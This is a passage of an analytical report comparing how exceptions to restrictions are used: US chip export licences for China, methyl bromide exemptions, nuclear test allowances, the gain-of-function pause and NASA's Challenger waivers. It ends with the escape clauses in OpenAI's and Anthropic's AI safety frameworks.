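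Suppliers who applied for licences to sell to Huawei and SMIC usually got them, even though both companies were on a blacklist. Outright refusals were even rarer for SMIC than for Huawei. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024), chairman Michael McCaul wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security had denied fewer than 1% of licence applications for SMIC. Most of the suppliers who didn't get a licence for SMIC must therefore have had their applications returned or been left waiting.

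McCaul blamed how officials had written the restriction on SMIC. The bureau had reserved its strictest treatment for tools "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10 nanometres or below, the more advanced generations. But many of the machines that make these chips can also make older ones, so they didn't meet that definition, and the bureau could approve them even though the policy was meant to stop SMIC from advancing.

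According to the law firm Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021), the bureau objected that the figures could "mislead industry" because they covered "an arbitrary snapshot in time". The objection is partly reasonable, because the period began less than three months after the August 2020 rule, when many foreign suppliers needed a licence for the first time. But figures for early 2022, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee later released, look similar, with more than $23 billion in approvals for listed Chinese companies and only 8% of licences denied.

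### Why the dollar figures overstate trade

A licence limits how much an exporter can sell and normally lasts four years. Exporters have good reason to ask for more than they expect to sell, because they would have to apply again to go over the limit. Two suppliers competing for the same order may also each get a licence for it, which counts the order twice.

The approved sums are far too large to represent actual shipments. Huawei said it bought about $11 billion of American components in 2018, the last full year before its listing. At that rate, the $61 billion approved would have covered more than five years of purchases. The comparison is rough, because by late 2020 some foreign-made parts needed licences too. SMIC's revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion, less than a tenth of the value of the exports approved for it.

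Officials also took some licences back. In January 2021, midway through the period the data cover, the outgoing Trump administration told Huawei suppliers, including Intel, that it was revoking some licences and intended to reject many pending applications. The Biden administration reportedly stopped approving most new exports to Huawei in early 2023. In May 2024 it revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei, a few weeks after Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor.

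The revocations suggest that the exceptions did not simply erode the controls. Officials tightened the Huawei exceptions over five years without having to change the company's listing, but they moved slowly, and Intel's sales to Huawei became a political embarrassment before the sales stopped.

### The chip factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan own chip factories in China. When the bureau restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, the rule also applied to these plants. Samsung made roughly 40% of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its DRAM (the working memory in computers) in Wuxi. Without an exception, the rule would have damaged two companies from an allied country and much of the world's memory supply.

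Within days, the bureau gave all three companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made the exemption open-ended for the Korean companies' plants by naming them "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved tools to them without individual licences. By May 2024, about a year and a half after the first exemptions, TSMC's factory in Nanjing had the same status.

The second Trump administration withdrew this status. On 29 August 2025 the bureau announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose it at the end of the year, and a few days later it told TSMC the same. The bureau planned to license whatever the existing plants needed to keep running, but not tools to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result.

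Requiring individual applications would have meant a great deal of paperwork for shipments the bureau intended to approve anyway. Around the end of 2025, it instead gave each company an annual approval covering its tools for 2026. The companies avoided most of the individual applications but lost their open-ended status. The US government can now reconsider each year, and a company planning a factory over ten years has to allow for that.

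There is no public figure for the value of tools that entered China this way. The exception ended up narrower than it was in 2024, and a restriction on upgrades remained in place.

### The H20 and the 15% payment

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. After the bureau restricted sales of its best chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions that fit under the limits. The bureau tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which it could sell without a waiver or a licence because the chip fell outside the rule.

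In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

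The payment raised legal questions because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia said later that August that the government had not yet published a rule putting the arrangement into effect.

Few H20 sales followed. Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

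### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The chip has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing speed. In a post quoted by ArcaMax, Trump wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America".

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter met several conditions:

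- The exports must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau must total no more than 50% of shipments to customers for use in the US.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and existing controls on military users and uses still apply.
- An independent laboratory in the US must test a sample from each shipment.

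An application without the required certification goes back to a presumption of denial. So do exports to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

The laboratory test also helps the government collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China have to enter the US for testing. The day before the rule took effect, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, but exempted chips used in American data centres and for some other domestic purposes. The proclamation does not mention the licensing rule, but Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the two cover some of the same chips. The charge is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

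The January rule was an amendment that, like the State Department's treatment of drones, lifted a presumption of denial for a whole class of products. It also capped the volume of sales to China, but the cap is looser than it sounds because it rises with Nvidia's H200 sales in the United States.

The effect of published conditions also depends on the people who apply them. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

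### How many chips were approved, and how many arrived

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, McCaul's successor as chairman, used a power in the export control law to publish the bureau's records on AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The bureau had approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

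That is about 26% of the chips requested, well below the rates for Huawei and SMIC, but those rates are shares of applications. The bureau could have approved most of the applications for AI chips while cutting the quantities, and some applications may still have been pending at the end of May.

The US cleared Tencent to receive 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Together they account for about 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr notes that some approved buyers joined it only after their licences were cleared. Their presence on the list makes the approvals hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping advanced chips from China's military, although the list does not itself prohibit exports.

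Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. The bureau approved more than four times that number in six months.

Shipments were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). EconoTimes (2026) reports that the released entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The delay was partly due to China, which had set up its own case-by-case import licences. The first H200s for Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

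By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China.

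The trade looks smaller in Nvidia's accounts. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales. If the 25% duty applied to the full $2.4 billion, the government would have collected about $600 million.

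On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason. The January rule permitting the trade remained in place.

### What Congress and the Treasury did

Many members of Congress wanted stricter limits than the administration did. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's bill to require licences for certain AI chips (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said it would handicap the President's strategy towards China. In mid-November the Senate was still considering several proposals, including one to let Congress review licences for AI chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026).

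The administration did move against another way around the controls. A Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any, and the older rules mostly covered physical exports. The House had passed a bill to cover remote access, but the bureau acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the power of 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain American-owned buyers.

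The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system. A major export control had therefore remained in the regulations for a year and a half without effect, and exporters had not needed waivers from it.

Commerce no longer seemed to fully control its own rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary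 Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the state of trade talks affected how strictly officials applied the controls, a factor that no published review policy mentions.

### Did the licences keep the controls workable or empty them?

Supporters of the licences argue that a total ban would have been impossible to sustain, and their best example is the chip factories. The US depends on companies in South Korea and Taiwan. It also needed similar controls from the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the most advanced chipmaking tools. Shutting down allied factories would have made that cooperation harder to get. This resembles the argument that a rule may never be adopted, or may not last, unless it allows exceptions.

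The commercial argument for selling chips to China is that the sales pay for American research and keep Chinese developers using American technology. Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

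The evidence is mixed on whether the exceptions made Chinese companies more dependent on American chips. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million chips, so they expected Chinese companies to want them. But after Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20 and the H200, Beijing held back both because it wanted its companies to rely less on American suppliers.

Critics reply that a control restricts little if nearly everyone who applies gets a licence. McCaul complained that the bureau denied few, if any, licences for Huawei, even for items on its main list of controlled technology, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, the kind of chip the 2020 restrictions on SMIC were supposed to prevent. The public records do not show which licensed tools, if any, SMIC used to make the processor.

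The controls still had some effect. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, after it lost access to TSMC's most advanced chips, though part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone brand. McCaul, in his letter criticising the licences, also credited the controls with curbing Huawei's advance in 5G networks. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, had not shipped one to China by 2025, and SMIC has had to use slower and more expensive methods.

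In April 2026, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools had strengthened America's lead, and that China was getting around them through smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Their statement gives no measurements, and both men favour tighter controls, but as critics of loose licensing, they have little reason to exaggerate what the existing rules had achieved.

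Controls had the clearest effects where governments granted few or no exceptions, as with TSMC's advanced chips for Huawei and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. For 4G parts and older tools, licensing mostly gave officials a record of the trade and the power to stop it later. The H200 is harder to classify because the US government allowed exports equal to several times Huawei's yearly output of AI chips, but the Chinese government limited how many reached Chinese companies.

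## Why do some exceptions stay rare while others become routine?

Exceptions seem most likely to stay rare when the office that grants them cannot extend them on its own. Growers' exemptions from a ban on the pesticide methyl bromide shrank almost to nothing, and the US used none of the 15 nuclear tests that Congress allowed in 1992. By contrast, US health officials exempted about half the projects halted by a funding pause on risky virus research, and NASA waived a safety restriction on the space shuttle's boosters for every flight the restriction covered, including the one that killed the Challenger crew. Differences in demand also explain much of this pattern, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

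### Methyl bromide: an exemption that shrank

Growers inject methyl bromide gas into soil to kill pests before planting. The gas also damages the ozone layer, so the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005. US rules had set a 2001 deadline, but Congress changed the law in 1998 to match the treaty. The US chose to join the treaty but needs the other members' agreement for exemptions, so the restriction is only partly self-imposed.

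The treaty allows "critical uses" where losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The Federal Register (2015) describes the process. Growers' groups apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with data on their use of the gas, their research and the alternatives. The EPA decides which uses qualify, and the State Department nominates them to the treaty's secretariat. A committee of outside specialists questions the nomination and recommends an amount, and the treaty's members decide. The EPA then issues allowances of one kilogram each, which expire at the end of the year. The whole process takes up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

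The specialists can recommend less than a country requests if they find workable alternatives, as UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) explains. The US still received about 90% of what it requested, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

| Year | Amount exempted for the US (tonnes) | US stocks from before 2005, at year end (tonnes) |
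|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 9,400 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | About 8,200 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | About 6,600 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | About 5,400 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | About 4,300 | 3,064 |
| 2010 | At most 3,572 | 1,803 |
| 2011 | At most 2,343 | 1,249 |
| 2012 | At most 1,261 | 627 |
| 2013 | At most 611 | 357 |
| 2014 | 442 (produced or imported) | 158 |
| 2015 | At most 745 | – |
| 2016 | 235 | – |

The figures for 2005 to 2009 are the EPA's percentages, converted to tonnes using the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes. The "at most" figures are UNEP's totals for all countries, which from 2015 include developing countries. The stock figures come from the EPA's *Methyl Bromide*.

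The exemption started out very large. The treaty had limited developed countries to 30% of their baseline just before the ban, according to the campaign group Beyond Pesticides, which calls the exemption a loophole. For 2005, the first year of the supposed phase-out, the US got approval for 37%, although part of that could come from stocks. An observer that year could reasonably have concluded that the exemption had cancelled out the ban.

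The US exception then shrank every year, even though the treaty's members kept approving most of what the US requested. They approved about 95% of the US request for 2005 and 86% for 2009, but the request itself halved over those four years. An exception can therefore be disappearing even when the approval rate is high.

The EPA did much of the screening before the US submitted any request. For 2016 it turned down Florida tomato growers, California almond growers and the golf course superintendents' association, among others, because it found they had feasible alternatives. The number of sectors the US nominated fell from 17 for 2006 to one for 2017. For 2025 the specialists received only one request worldwide, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a Canadian strawberry nursery. The EPA still accepts applications every September.

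Growers used more gas than the exemptions covered, because the ban applied to new production and imports but not to existing stocks. US stocks fell by more than 12,800 tonnes in the ten years to the end of 2014, and pesticide labels did not limit their use to critical uses and quarantine until 2015. Stocks also make the worldwide figure look better than it should. UNEP's specialists think developing countries may still hold about 1,000 tonnes that nobody has to report.

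By contrast, a second exception in the same treaty has stayed in heavy use. It lets countries use methyl bromide without a cap to treat goods for quarantine or before shipping, for instance to kill beetles in logs. The Ozone Secretariat (2019) put this use at about 10,000 tonnes in 2017, 70 times the amount subject to the ban, and found that it had stayed at or above that level for twenty years. The gas may be harder to replace in quarantine because treatments have to meet strict standards, but several governments, including the US, Japan and Brazil, cut their quarantine use by at least half. Other countries' increases cancelled out those cuts, and a worldwide cap could have prevented that.

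### The nuclear tests nobody used

In 1992 Congress suspended US nuclear tests for nine months. According to The Independent, President George H. W. Bush was reluctant to sign the law but did so because it was attached to funding for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. After the suspension, the law allowed up to 15 more tests before 30 September 1996. They had to address specific safety or reliability problems in US warheads, and up to three could be for Britain, which had no test site of its own (Arms Control Today, *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing*, 2019).

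In February 1993, every national security agency favoured carrying out all 15 permitted tests, at five a year, and none supported extending the moratorium, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (Graham, 2021). President Clinton extended it anyway that July, and the allowance expired unused.

Using the allowance would have done serious diplomatic damage. Russia and France had also stopped testing, and supporters of the 1992 law argued that a US halt would help President Boris Yeltsin resist Russian officers who wanted to rebuild their nuclear arsenal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The Clinton administration was also negotiating a worldwide test ban. According to the Congressional Record, it opposed a Senate amendment on testing in 1996 because it thought the amendment could derail those talks, and said it could get "legislative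 relief" from Congress if tests became necessary.

The law contains another exception, which has been available for far longer. It bans US tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*). India and Pakistan met that condition in May 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since. On a plain reading, the law stopped prohibiting US tests in 1998, so presidents have kept the moratorium by choice since then.

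That makes it less secure than a ban. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The 1992 provision was still law in 2026, and there has been no publicly known US nuclear explosion since 1992.

### The pause on virus experiments

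Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. In October 2014, after safety incidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also stopped existing contract work but asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily, according to HHS, the US health department.

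Under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the head of a funding agency could make an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". NIH is the main US funder of medical research, so for many projects its own director judged whether the agency could keep funding them.

When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins told The New York Times that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. That is a waiver rate of 48%, which is high for a standard that sounds suited to emergencies.

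Some of the exceptions may have corrected a pause that officials first applied too broadly. The policy did not cover routine testing of natural viruses, but Stacey Schultz-Cherry, an influenza researcher, said NIH had ordered her to stop work that included tracking flu viruses already in circulation. Other exceptions were plausibly urgent. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS, pointed out that the pause came during a run of new cases, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The government later replaced the pause with case-by-case review, so researchers then needed an approval instead of an exception.

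### NASA's waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Engineers had not expected the gas to touch the rings, but rings repeatedly came back damaged from earlier flights.

NASA first waived a rule for the shuttle's seals in 1983. The rule required critical parts to survive a single failure, but tests had convinced managers that the second ring might not work as a backup once pressure bent the joint. NASA headquarters signed the waiver on 28 March, a week before the next launch. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, two managers linked the approval to that launch, but the official who signed it denied any connection.

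In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster joint from an April shuttle flight and found that its main ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches, more than the predicted maximum of 0.090, and had also damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. By NASA's definition, this meant the shuttle could not fly until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not recur.

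Mulloy then waived his own constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data before each launch and checking that the damage was still within past experience. NASA's rules required him to report constraints to the next level of management, but the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Five days before that launch, staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said he had waived the constraint for Challenger too, but the Commission found no record of that waiver.

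The waivers did not directly cause the Challenger accident. The waived constraint arose from damage to the joint at the rocket's nozzle. The joint that failed was between two sections of the casing, and NASA had recorded no similar constraint for it. Both joints had the same kind of seal, however, so a serious investigation of the nozzle joint might have led managers to question the casing joint.

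#### Normalisation of deviance

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time". The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a fuller account in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers would find unexpected damage, review it, and use tests or calculations to argue that the seal still had a safety margin. When the shuttle returned safely, they came to see that level of damage as normal, so the next review started from a lower standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

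Vaughan set out to find misconduct but concluded that the apparent violations she studied were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). On her view, a waiver system can fail even when everyone follows its rules. At NASA, waivers became easier to use each time a flight returned safely.

A safe flight was weak evidence that the next one would be safe. If the seals had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, six flights in a row would still return safely about 78% of the time (0.96^6 ≈ 0.78). Mulloy's six waivers could easily have looked justified even if the danger had been that high.

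The Commission's record fits parts of Vaughan's account poorly. The managers broke a NASA rule by failing to report the constraint. Several engineers became more alarmed as the flights went on. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that the company risked losing a flight, and his colleague Robert Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors. Pressure to reach 24 flights a year also gave NASA managers a reason to keep flying, whatever they thought of the seals. Still, Thiokol told NASA headquarters in August 1985 that it was safe to continue under certain conditions, so gradual acceptance had affected more people than Mulloy.

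### Which features go with rare use?

The table adds the defence and export cases to these four, and lists the treaty's two methyl bromide exceptions separately.

| Case | Trigger standard | Authority | Outside review | Time limit | Publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Market disruption and no feasible alternative | Treaty members, then the EPA | Technical panel | One year | Amounts and reasons | US exemption fell from 37% of baseline to under 1% |
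| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Use falls in an exempt class | None needed | None | None | Totals | About 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide |
| Nuclear tests, 1993–96 | Specific safety or reliability problem | President | Congress fixed the number | September 1996 | A test is hard to hide | 0 of 15 used |
| Virus experiments | "Urgently necessary" | Head of the funding agency | None required | None stated | Totals, afterwards | 10 of 21 projects excepted |
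| Shuttle seals | Good reason to think the problem won't recur | Booster project manager | None | One flight | None | Waived for all seven flights |
| Autonomous weapons review | "Urgent military need" | Deputy Secretary of Defense | None | None | Notice to Congress since December 2025 | No known waiver |
| Cluster munitions for Ukraine | "Important to the security interests" of the US | Secretary of State | None | Fixed sum each time | Notices, some with little detail | Used 12 times in 17 months |
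| Satellites for China | "National interest" | President | None | None | Yes, at first without reasons | 20 of 21 known requests approved |
| Huawei licences, 2020–21 | Case by case or presumption of denial | Commerce, with other departments | None | Usually four years | Released by Congress | About two-thirds of applications approved |
| AI chips for China, 2025–26 | Conditions on supply, buyers and testing | Commerce, with other departments | Laboratory test of the chips | Usually four years | Released by Congress | About 26% of requested chips approved |

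Strict wording does not reliably keep exceptions rare. Almost half the virus projects received exceptions under the "urgently necessary" standard, and NASA's standard was also demanding on paper. A standard restrains people only if someone checks whether they have met it, and for the shuttle, Mulloy did the checking himself.

Senior approval did not keep waivers rare either. Presidents approved nearly every satellite, and a Secretary of State repeatedly renewed the waiver for Ukraine. Seniority may still have some value. NASA's top managers might have asked harder questions if they had known about the problems with the seals, and the Commission thought Challenger might not have launched if the warnings had reached them clearly.

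Short time limits worked only where the office using the exception needed someone else's agreement to renew it. NASA's waivers lasted a single flight, the shortest limit in the table, but Mulloy could issue another whenever he needed one. The US had to go back to the treaty's other members for more methyl bromide, and Clinton would have needed a new law to keep the unused tests available after September 1996. Both of these exceptions also had a fixed maximum. The notices for Ukraine had a maximum value too, but the administration could raise the total by issuing another notice.

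Publicly reporting exceptions seems to keep them rare only if the reports give reasons as well as numbers. Satellite waivers were public but nearly automatic until Congress demanded detailed justifications, though other causes may have ended them. Applicants for methyl bromide exemptions had to submit their reasons in advance, and specialists could check those reasons against the experience of growers elsewhere.

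Outside review is harder to judge because only the critical-use exemptions had a full version of it. The treaty's process cut US requests by only about 10%. It may have had more influence before the US submitted its requests, if the EPA rejected weak applications because it expected the treaty's specialists to reject them.

### Perhaps demand decides

Another explanation is that a rule's drafting matters little, and exceptions become routine when people badly want what the rule forbids. This fits most of the cases in the table. NASA had a launch schedule to meet, Ukraine was running out of shells, and chipmakers stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. The Pentagon, by contrast, probably had no weapon that needed its review in the years before 2019.

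Demand for methyl bromide also fell as growers found substitutes. Date growers, rice millers and pet food makers did not apply for exemptions for 2016. In 2014 suppliers produced or imported 442 tonnes for critical uses but sold only 356, so that year's limit exceeded demand.

However, the rules helped cause that fall in demand. Applicants had to show that they were researching alternatives, and growers who expected a smaller allowance each year had good reason to switch. The process also blocked some remaining demand, since the growers the EPA turned down for 2016 still wanted the gas.

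The nuclear tests are the clearest evidence against the demand explanation, because the agencies wanted them and the law allowed them, but none took place. Demand is a useful explanation only when there is separate evidence of it, such as applications, orders or the agencies' position in February 1993. If demand means whatever the final decision-maker wants after weighing the drawbacks, it will explain every outcome, including those caused by how the clause was drafted. So it isn't enough to reply that Clinton, who made the final decision, didn't want the tests.

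### What ten cases cannot settle

Of the features in the table, the need for someone else's agreement to extend an exception is the best candidate for explaining why some exceptions stay rare. Critical uses and nuclear tests both had this feature, and they are two of the three cases where exceptions were rare or became rare, along with the autonomous weapons review. If the feature made no difference, the chance that both cases with it would be among those three is about 7% (3 of the 45 possible pairs from ten cases). But the table has five features, and if each had the same 7% chance of a lucky match, at least one would match about 30% of the time.

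Even that is generous, because the ten cases are not a fair sample. They have unusually good public records, often because something went wrong. A presidential commission studied Mulloy's waivers because Challenger was destroyed, and nobody has examined other NASA waivers as closely to see how many were sensible.

NASA and Thiokol managers made a similar mistake the night before the Challenger launch. They looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern in the temperatures. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F. For waivers, the equivalent of the undamaged flights would be the cases where an official considered granting a waiver and decided against it, which rarely leave a public record.

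## What escape clauses do AI developers' safety frameworks contain, and who can use them?

OpenAI's chief executive can lower the company's required safeguards if a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic once had a similar clause, but since February 2026 its policy has promised to delay a dangerous model only in two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing. At both companies, the executives who run the business also judge whether these conditions are met, although Anthropic's executives need approval from others in one kind of case.

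### How the frameworks tie abilities to safeguards

A developer chooses the abilities it considers most dangerous, sets a capability threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before continuing development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in the first area if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and, before releasing it, make it hard to misuse, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it.

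### Anthropic's earlier exits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy had contained an escape clause from that commitment since its first version.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and where AI could help with defence. Ordinary commercial competition would fall far short of this standard. The company would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its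 reasons publicly as far as it could.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy made its escape clause much easier to use. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic could lower its own required safeguards. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation, but it no longer had to consult a government before acting.

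### Anthropic's 2026 policy

The latest known version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. An appendix sets out three situations in which Anthropic makes further promises.

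| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | "Clear evidence" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
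| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's two promises to delay leave a large gap, because neither applies if even one competitor near the frontier lacks strong safeguards. The first applies only if no competitor is close, and the second only if every close competitor has strong safeguards. If four competitors are close and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all four can do so is only 41% (0.8^4), and Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it.

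Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic remained bound by its own rules if it could not tell whether a rival had crossed a threshold without safeguards. It now makes no promise to delay when it cannot tell how close its rivals are or how well they protect their models. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

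Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable for a company that would be overtaken, and the first promise covers the case where it would not be. Its weakness is that several companies can make it at the same time, each citing the others as the reason it cannot stop.

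The appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 listed the same three situations. In April the company added that it might still pause in other circumstances, but did not commit to doing so. Anthropic (2026) calls this a clarification, saying it had always been free to pause.

#### Who has to approve

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety policy, approve each report and make the resulting decisions about developing and releasing models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

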